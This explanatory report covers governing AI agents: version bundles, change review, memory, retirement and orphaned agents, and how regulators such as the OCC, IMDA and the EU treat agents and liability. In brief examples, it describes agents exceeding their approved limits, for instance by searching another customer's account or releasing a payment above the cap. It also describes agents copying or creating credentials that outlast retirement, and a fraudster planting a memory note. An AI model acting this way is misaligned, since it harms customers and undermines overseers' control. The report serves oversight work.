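After the shop stops a faulty agent, it will probably rewrite an instruction or remove a tool before restarting it. The restarted agent differs from the one that passed the tests, so the shop has to decide whether the old approval still applies.

A fraud model's version is largely its code, training data and weights (the numbers it learned in training). These normally change only when the team releases an update, so a new version number is a fairly simple sign that the model needs testing. An agent's behaviour depends on more parts, and different people can change them.

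| Part | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Complaints department | A new sentence about late parcels |
| Model | The vendor | A new version replaces the old one |
| Tools | Engineers, or the company that runs the tool | The refund service adds a field |
| Permissions | Security team | The limit per refund rises |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever edits the returns policy | The return period shrinks from 60 days to 30 |
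| Memory | The agent itself | A note about an earlier case |
| Sub-agents | Another team | The policy-search agent gets a new model |

An agent's version number therefore has to cover the whole bundle. "Refund agent 14" might stand for one dated model version, version 31 of the instructions, version 12 of the returns policy and version 9 of the permissions. If someone edits the returns policy, the agent becomes refund agent 15, even if no engineer changed anything.

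The vendor's model is the hardest part to keep unchanged. Vendors commonly offer a fixed version under a dated name and another name that always points to the newest version. The shop should use the fixed version, but the vendor may still withdraw it on its own schedule. At PwC Singapore, according to a case study by IMDA, the team that built a report-drafting agent watches for model changes and manages the updates, so the employees who use the agent don't have to.

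The shop can also look for unannounced changes by running the same 50 complaints every night and comparing the decisions. If a change affects 10% of complaints, the 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them, but if it affects only 1%, the chance is about 40%. A single different decision doesn't prove that the agent has changed, because its decisions also vary a little from run to run.

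### Agentic Configuration Management

Software engineers have long used configuration management to identify the parts of a system, control changes to them and record which versions make up a release. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, by Quessadda-Vial (2026) of the consultancy PwC, adapts this practice to agents.

In her model, each prompt, tool, policy or other part is a configuration item with revisions that nobody can edit. Changing one word of a prompt creates a new revision with its own identifier and digest, a short code computed from the content that changes whenever the content does. A release baseline lists the exact revision of every item in a release, so a year later the shop could look up what refund agent 14 consisted of. For a rented model, the shop could record only the vendor's version name, because it doesn't have the weights.

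A revision passes through up to six states: draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived. It can never return to an earlier one. A team that wants to be able to roll back quickly should therefore leave the previous version in the released state until it is confident that the new one works.

The model also records which items depend on which. When someone changes the refund instructions, the software marks them as changed, then marks the agent that uses them, then any workflow that uses the agent, and so on until there is nothing left to mark. A mark means that someone should reassess the item, though it may still work well. The type of dependency determines whether the mark can block the item's use, only gives a warning, or doesn't spread at all. The company has to decide what evidence it needs before it clears a mark.

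The evidence for the model is limited. Quessadda-Vial ran 27 scenarios on each of three frameworks for building agents, and all produced the expected results. But she acknowledges that the model, the scenarios and the expected results all come from the same study. She then measured how far changes spread through a configuration of 11 items. Replacing the language model affected five items, and the two smaller changes affected two each. She counts these as nine cases because she tested three changes on three frameworks, but the figures were identical across frameworks, so the nine cases provide little more evidence than three would.

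In a separate test with 13 items, checking only direct dependents found six of the nine affected items, while following the whole chain found all nine. Quessadda-Vial built this configuration to contain indirect dependencies, so the test shows that a one-step check can miss affected items, but not how often this would happen in a real company. The study did not measure whether the method saves reviewers time or prevents bad releases, and it leaves long-term memory and continual learning for later work.

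### Small changes with large effects

IMDA warns that small changes can have larger effects as an agentic system becomes more complex. It gives no measurements, but the refund agent shows how this can happen.

Suppose someone changes the agent's instructions from "Refund items that arrive damaged" to "Refund items that customers report as damaged". The agent used to ask for a photo and refuse ten unsupported claims a day. Now it pays them, which costs the shop $800 a day at $80 per claim. The policy enforcement point allows the payments because each is under $200 and the day's total stays below the cap.

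Parts can also interact. For example, an agent that can read any order can send out customers' addresses once it gets an e-mail tool. Six tools form 15 pairs, and a seventh tool adds six more. Testing only the new tool would miss problems caused by these combinations.

### Matching the tests to the change

IMDA recommends that companies define in advance what triggers a review. Its examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. The depth of the review should depend on the risk. A minor change, such as refining a prompt, may get a lighter review. A new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

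This is sensible, but the sentence about damaged goods could easily pass as a prompt refinement. The shop should classify a change by its possible effects, whichever part of the agent it changes. An instruction to use customers' first names can have a light review, but an instruction about who gets money needs a more thorough one. The table shows how the shop might handle five changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Who approves |
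|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction about damaged goods | Complaints about damage, including some that deserve no refund, and a sample of other complaints | Head of complaints |
| New model version | All tests, several runs each, then a trial on 1% of complaints | The agent's owner and the lead engineer |
| New tool for sending e-mail | Tool calls, error recovery, access to other customers' data, and combinations with existing tools | The agent's owner and the security team |
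| Limit per refund raised from $200 to $500 | The enforcement point at $500 and $501, decisions on refunds between $200 and $500, and attempted fraud | Finance manager |
| A month of accumulated memory | The same complaints with and without the memory, and a check for leaks between customers | Head of complaints, or the agent's owner if decisions have changed |

Nobody should approve a change they requested themselves. If the head of complaints wrote the new instruction, the agent's owner should approve it.

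The higher limit doesn't change the model, but it removes the employee who used to check refunds between $200 and $500. The shop can estimate the risk from its records of which of these requests employees refused. If they refused six of the last 200, about 3% would have gone through wrongly without them. The true figure may be higher, since tired employees approve some requests they should refuse. At five requests a day, collecting 200 takes 40 days.

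### What the agent remembers

An agent that keeps notes between cases can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, the refund agent might handle a case involving an obviously broken glass and write "No photo needed for glassware". If it reads this note in every later case, its reasonable decision in one case becomes a rule. A fraudster could also try to plant a note by asking the agent to remember that his account never needs photos.

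Rolling back the instructions would not remove either note, so the shop needs to save copies of the memory along with the other parts of each version in case it has to restore an earlier one.

It can also limit what the agent writes. Facts about one customer, such as her preferred language, can go into her own record, where they affect only her cases. A note that would apply to everyone can wait in a queue until an employee accepts it. Once accepted, it is effectively a new instruction and should go through the same tests. Notes can have an expiry date, so that one about a Christmas delivery problem doesn't still affect refunds in June.

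The team can measure the memory's effect by running the same complaints through the agent with its current memory and with an empty one. If the agent refuses 12% of claims with an empty memory and 7% with the current one, the memory has made it more generous, and the team has to find out whether the extra refunds are correct. If the team tested only with an empty memory, it would learn little about the agent that customers deal with.

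### Review by date or by event

The table describes review by event, in which a change triggers the tests. The alternative is to review every agent on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter. If someone gives an agent an unnecessary permission at a random point in the quarter, the agent will keep it until the next review, which will be about six and a half weeks away on average and up to three months away.

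SC Media reports the views of two managers at Saviynt, which sells software for managing the identities and permissions of people and agents. Vibhuti Sinha says developers often give an agent broad access so that it works in early tests, then forget to narrow it. Manish Acharya wants owners to be able to check an agent's permissions at any time and remove those it no longer needs. Saviynt benefits if companies agree. Owners who can check at any time may also never do so, and a fixed review date at least gives them a deadline.

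If the shop reviews an agent only after specific events, it can miss changes that nobody reports. Customers may start buying different products, fraudsters may change their methods, or the vendor may alter its model without notice. A scheduled test can detect some of these changes even if none of the shop's version numbers have changed. The shop should therefore test the agent after every significant change, and by a set date even if no change has been reported. Sinha similarly recommends that owners confirm an agent's access periodically and again when its capabilities or connections change.

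### How often to change an agent

Every change makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant. If the agent pays 50 refunds a day and the shop changes it every day, each version handles only 50 refunds. Even if all of them are correct, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. It would be about 0.9% with weekly changes and about 0.2% with monthly changes.

Slower updates also have drawbacks. If the shop left the faulty sentence about damaged goods in place until the end of a 30-day cycle, it would lose $24,000. It should correct such an error immediately and save less urgent changes for a scheduled release. But if five changes go out together and the agent gets worse, the team has to work out which one caused the problem.

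Detecting a decline also takes a lot of testing. If the agent makes a wrong decision on 2% of complaints and a change raises this to 4%, the team must test each version on about 1,140 complaints to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level). In a test on 50 complaints, the agent would make one error on average before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

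### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical software face a similar conflict, because significant changes to a device have traditionally required a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review future changes together with the device, so that the maker can later introduce them without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their impact.

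A plan does not cover every change the maker might later want to make. An FDA draft on medical devices in general, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, calls for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA cleared or approved in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan.

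Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, is one device updated under a plan. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and result on a breathing test, and falls back on version 1 if these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

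Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, compared with 41.0% for version 1. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of those who did not, compared with 86.6%. The plan required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse on both measures. For detection, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Version 2 therefore passed, although the study did not establish that it was better.

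Ten points is a wide margin for software that detects only 41% of cases. If each new version only had to come within ten points of the last one, a few updates could make the software useless. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, FDA's framework prevents this by having the maker compare an update with the version that the agency originally authorised. The shop should likewise compare each new agent with the last one that went through a full review. Otherwise, ten updates that each lose half a point would go unnoticed and leave the agent five points worse.

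The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent. The owner might approve in advance any rewording of the agent's replies and the vendor's next model version, if the updated agent is at most two points worse on 1,000 new complaints and never reveals another customer's data in the tests. The plan couldn't cover an unspecified new tool, because nobody can write the tests before knowing what the tool does. Fibresolve is easier to plan for because both versions answer the same yes-or-no question.

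### Retiring an agent

A fraud model stops affecting customers once it no longer scores payments, but a disused agent may still have credentials and scheduled tasks, so it can keep acting. Even unused code can be dangerous if someone switches it on again, as Knight Capital found with its old Power Peg trading code.

The shop should first find out who depends on the agent. It can check the agent's logs for the programs and people that have called it, but the logs need to go back more than a year, because a program that prepares the annual accounts may call the agent only once a year. Each of these users needs a replacement for the agent and time to switch. If employees will take over the work, they need to know how to do it. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills when agents do their tasks, and may then be unable to carry out a critical process by hand.

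On the retirement date, the shop stops sending new complaints to the agent and gives its unfinished cases to employees, because a customer who has sent back a sofa still expects her refund. The shop then cancels the agent's scheduled tasks, revokes its credentials and removes its connections to other systems. SC Media also recommends blocking further calls to the agent and keeping a permanent record of who approved the retirement and what access the company removed.

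Credentials need special care because the agent may have copied them or created new ones, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A week after retirement, somebody at the shop should try the old credentials and check that every system rejects them.

The shop also has to decide what to do with the agent's memory and logs. It may need the logs for months, in case a customer disputes a refund or an investigator discovers an old mistake. It can usually delete the memory sooner, first saving a copy if the logs don't record what the agent knew. Giving the memory to a new agent would preserve useful information, but it would also carry over notes such as the one about glassware, so the shop should test the new agent with that memory in place.

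Finally, the owner closes the agent's entry in the company's register. Under Quessadda-Vial's model, nobody can reactivate an archived revision. If the shop wants the agent back next Christmas, it has to create and approve a new revision. This rule is useful because the returns policy and the vendor's model may have changed in the meantime.

### Agents whose owner has left

An agent's owner can also leave before anyone decides to retire the agent. If the agent runs under the owner's personal account, it may stop in the middle of a case when the company closes that account. If it has its own credentials, as it should, it keeps running, but its alerts may go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

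Acharya told SC Media that agents without a human owner are the biggest threat Saviynt currently sees. He gave no figures, and Saviynt sells a remedy. A company can measure its own problem by comparing its register of agents with its staff list. It should also search its login systems for unregistered agents, which are unlikely to have a known owner.

The date of an agent's last action is a less reliable guide to whether it should be retired. An agent that prepares a yearly tax report looks inactive for eleven months, while one that copies customer data every night looks active even if nobody has used the copies since its owner left. Someone has to find out whether the agent's work is still needed.

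SC Media argues that every agent needs a named person, not just a department, as its owner. IMDA would accept a department or even a supervising agent. A named person is easier to reach and more likely to feel responsible, but a department usually outlasts any one employee. The shop could assign the refund agent to the post of head of complaints and record who currently holds it, so that ownership passes to each new holder of the post.

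The handover should happen before the owner's last day, while she can still explain what the agent does and which permissions it needs. If nobody accepts the agent within, say, two weeks, the shop can suspend it. Any department that still needs it will probably complain, and the shop can ask that department to provide the new owner.

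## Who answers for an agent, and what do regulators require?

Naming an owner settles who looks after an agent inside a company. But several companies may have helped build and run the agent, and a customer who loses money or a regulator who wants an explanation needs to know which one is responsible. Regulators have rules and guidance for predictive models, but US bank regulators have decided that their own guidance does not cover agents.

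### Where US bank regulators draw the line

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates", which include fraud scores.

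Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks should still use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for them. The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them.

Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks a payment, and an AI agent then chats with the customer and decides whether to release it. The guidance covers the fraud score but not the agent's decision. It also wouldn't cover a simple rule that replaced the agent and released the payment once the customer entered a code. Its scope depends on how a system works, so it may cover one system that can release a payment but not another.

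The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

### Validating a model and validating an agent

Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence from its developers and enough standing to get it changed. If the bank urgently needs an unvalidated model, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Validation has three parts, and each raises a difficulty with agents.

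| Part | Question for a fraud or credit model | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Do the design, assumptions and data make sense? | The bank can examine the instructions and permissions, but usually not the design of a rented language model |
| Outcomes analysis | Do the estimates match what happened later? | Many actions have no later result that shows whether they were right |
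| Ongoing monitoring | Does the model still work as customers and markets change? | The agent itself may change when someone edits its instructions or the vendor updates the model |

Outcomes analysis is the worst fit for agents. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 50 of them should default. If 80 do, and the defaults are independent, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The bank can then conclude, without anyone judging the individual loans, that it should adjust or rebuild the model.

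An agent's decisions often produce no such figure. If the agent tells a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, she may give up, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations and judge them.

The agent can also get the right result in a way the bank would never allow. It might confirm a customer's identity by looking through her husband's account and then correctly release her payment. This would count as a success under outcomes analysis.

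Conceptual soundness is less of a problem for agents than it seems. The agencies accept that studying a model's theory may be impractical and that comparing it with other models may work better. They also recognise that vendors may not share their code or data, but still expect banks to test what they buy. A bank can compare an agent with other models and test it.

Other parts of the guidance apply to agents almost unchanged. For instance, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. Ten agents built on the same rented language model share such a risk, because one bad update could affect all ten on the same day.

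### A framework for bank examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The title of OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, which includes ordinary customer service chatbots.

The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. The April guidance would probably not have counted the rules-based agent as a model. The newer approach is more useful for systems that act, and would have ranked Knight Capital's order router, which contained no learned model, among the riskiest systems.

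Of the framework's 16 components, the one covering an agent's purpose differs most from model validation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), examiners may treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank has approved its agent to release payments of up to $500, and the agent releases a genuine payment of $900. Nobody has lost money, but the bank never decided to let the agent take that risk, and the next $900 payment may be fraudulent.

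An examiner can identify such a failure only if the bank has written down the agent's limits precisely enough to test. For example, an examiner could test "releases payments of up to $500 after the customer confirms them in the app", but "helps customers with blocked payments" is too vague. Mayer Brown recommends putting similar limits in the contract if a vendor runs the agent. In the firm's example, a customer service agent may answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim.

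The framework also describes four levels of risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that determine the level:

- the consequences of a decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- its effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- how well people can explain the output
- where the system comes from

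The lowest level covers tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data, while the highest covers partly or fully autonomous systems that can have a large effect on customers or finances. Examiners can therefore put the same language model at the lowest level when it drafts internal notes and near the highest when it releases payments. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not mandate a formula for combining the factors or set fixed controls for each level. This leaves room for judgement, but two examiners could rate the same agent differently.

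Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines two terms the OCC uses for human supervision. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Steptoe adds that naming a reviewer may not be enough, because the reviewer also needs the information, authority and practical ability to stop a mistake. The firm also notes that validating a system once before release may not be enough if its output varies or its vendor can change it.

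### What banks actually have to do

Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements. According to Steptoe, the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But a bank will find it hard to ignore the questions once an examiner asks them.

Examiners had begun asking banks about AI before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported questions about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches". By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), examiners were also asking what limits banks put on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether banks can trace each decision and shut an agent down. Both articles rely on anonymous sources, but the questions closely match the framework.

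The binding duties come from older laws on particular activities. A bank must not discriminate against borrowers or mislead customers, whether it uses an employee, a credit model or an agent. The SEC's market-access rule works the same way for brokers. These laws fully cover the use of agents, but they give a bank little help in deciding how many test runs are enough or which actions need approval.

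More specific rules may come later. In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would ask companies and the public for their views before the agencies decide what to do. There was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a general review of how the agency inspects banks' computer systems.

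### Agents that customers send

Banks also have to deal with agents they did not deploy. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent trying to act in her account, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell it from the customer. Even if the agent identifies itself, the bank doesn't know what the customer has allowed it to do. She may have asked it to pay an electricity bill, and it may now be trying to transfer her savings. The bank therefore risks blocking a legitimate payment or helping a thief.

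A bank can solve this for its own agents by issuing them identities and tokens, but for other people's agents it needs a standard that many companies share. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, started an initiative on the secure use of agents and asked for comments. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that two banking associations replied by asking for voluntary guidance, practical examples of secure connections, and a "nutrition label" that gives basic facts about a system and more detail when the risk is higher.

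Banks prefer guidance to rules. A label could help a bank choose a vendor, but it wouldn't prove that a particular customer has authorised a particular transfer. Proving that would require a record of what the agent may do, signed by the customer, and a way for the bank to check it. Even then, properly authorised agents could all move their owners' money out of a troubled bank within minutes, which is Barr's other worry.

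### Singapore's division of responsibilities

Singapore's IMDA first published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework is also voluntary and covers agents in any industry. Its four dimensions are limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users to use agents responsibly.

IMDA holds that the organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for its actions. But the deployer usually depends on other companies. IMDA names six roles, which the table applies to the refund agent. The last column gives examples of what each role could reasonably contribute.

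| Role | Who it is | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Notice before it withdraws or changes a version |
| Platform provider | The company whose platform the agent runs on | A separate identity for each agent, and logs |
| Tooling provider | The payment company behind the refund service | Access keys that allow refunds but no other payments |
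| System provider | The company that assembled the agent | Test results and an accurate description of what the agent can do |
| Deployer | The shop | Permissions, monitoring and an answer to complaints |
| End user | A customer, or an employee who works with the agent | Reports of mistakes |

One company can have several of these roles. If the shop builds its own agent, for instance, it is both system provider and deployer.

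IMDA lists detailed duties only for teams inside the deploying organisation. Leaders decide what the company may use agents for, and product teams build, test and monitor them. Security teams set basic protections and attack the agents to find weaknesses, while users follow the rules and report faults. IMDA recommends settling matters such as security, performance and data protection in contracts with outside companies. If a vendor won't reveal how its agent handles data or won't log the agent's tool calls, the deployer should restrict the agent or find an alternative.

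This is good advice for a large company, but a small shop may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. IMDA's framework also does not determine who pays when several companies contribute to a mistake. Suppose the payment company renames a field without notice, the model substitutes the wrong name, and a customer gets two refunds. The shop is accountable to its customers, but the three companies have to work out how to divide the loss.

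### The European Union's general categories

The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. An agent's legal treatment depends largely on its purpose. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, so these duties would not normally apply to the bank's fraud model. They would not normally apply to the shop's refund agent either, although its provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

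An agent that reads job applications and rejects candidates would be high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
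| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent people with the authority to do so |
| After release | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and report serious incidents |

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A fraud model only scores payments, so it can't easily acquire a new purpose. But if a manager tells a general office agent to "rank these 80 applicants and reject the bottom half", that instruction may make his company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

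In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU has also extended its product liability rules to software. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, but only for injury, property damage, or the loss of data they didn't use for work. Someone whose agent deletes her family photos might therefore have a claim, but the directive doesn't cover a purely financial loss, such as a refund that is $50 too low.

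Other laws apply only to companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 (2025), for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A shop that rents such a model does not have those duties, and the developer's compliance does not show how well the shop's agent handles refunds.

### When the agent promises too much

A Canadian small-claims tribunal dealt with a chatbot's mistaken promise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, travelled and applied for the reduction,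 and Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

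The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. It still helps show how a court might treat three mistakes by the refund agent.

In the first, a customer asks before buying a sofa how long she has to return it. The agent tells her 60 days, but the shop has shortened the period to 30. She buys the sofa and tries to return it after 45 days. This is close to Moffatt's case because she relied on the answer when deciding to buy. A correct policy on another page may not protect the shop, since one did not protect Air Canada.

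In the second case, the customer with the $60 kettle says a manager promised him $150, and the agent agrees to pay. His claim is much weaker because he had already bought the kettle, so the agent's promise did not lead him to spend anything, and he knows he invented the manager's approval. The shop could strengthen its position further by having the agent state in the conversation that only an employee can approve compensation above the purchase price.

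In the third mistake, the agent sends $120 to the wrong customer. This time the shop wants money back. Many legal systems let someone recover a mistaken payment, but the details vary. The woman whose lamp broke is still entitled to her refund, whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the order database.

The shop might then try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor. Its chances depend mostly on the contract and on whether it can prove what went wrong.

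### Who should bear the loss?

One view is that the deployer should answer for everything its agent does. This is simplest for customers, who know which shop they dealt with but not who supplied its software. It also gives the shop a reason to be careful, since the shop decides whether the agent can pay $200 or $2,000. IMDA's framework and the *Moffatt* decision both tend to support this view.

The objection to holding the deployer responsible is that it doesn't control the whole system. A shop can't inspect a rented model and may not know that the vendor has changed it. If shops pay for every mistake, the vendor has less reason to prevent mistakes, even though it could fix a fault once for all its customers. Suppose a faulty update costs each of 1,000 shops $5,000. A week of testing by the vendor might have prevented the $5 million loss, but none of the shops could have found the fault before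 the update arrived.

Sharing responsibility along the supply chain would give the vendor a stronger incentive. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, OCC examiners may look at whether a bank's contracts settle who is responsible for a model's errors and for harm to customers. US bank regulators have also proposed guidance on outside suppliers that covers subcontractors, insurance and promises to compensate a bank for losses, as The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports.

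Courts may hold a vendor directly responsible as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which makes software that employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his discrimination claim go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

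Even when companies share responsibility, contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay. If the limit in the example above is a yearly fee of $2,000, each shop still loses $3,000. The companies must also work out whose part failed, and the best automatic methods for finding the faulty step in an agent's run are still wrong more than half the time on a common benchmark. A customer could wait months while the shop, the system provider and the payment company blame one another. Contracts also don't help outsiders such as Services Australia, which had no agreement with OpenAI covering the agent that opened its files.

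These two views can be combined. The deployer can compensate the customer first and then claim from whichever supplier caused the mistake. The customer gets her money quickly, and companies with access to the logs argue about the cause. This works only if the deployer has kept its traces and its contract gives it a right to see the vendor's.

A third approach is to insure the loss. Insurance can pay a customer even if the shop has gone bankrupt, and an insurer can require tests and spending limits before it offers cover. Demand for cover is likely to grow. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies leave large gaps. The percentage is so large partly because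 there were few such cases in 2021.

However, insurers have little experience to base prices on, and agents' losses may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and the number rarely differs much from 100. If all the shops use the same model and a single fault hits them together once in 100 years, the average yearly cost is also $5 million. But in the year of the fault, the insurer owes $500 million, which it may not have. To limit that risk, it would have to restrict how many of its customers depend on one model, or exclude from coverage the failures that shops can't prevent themselves.
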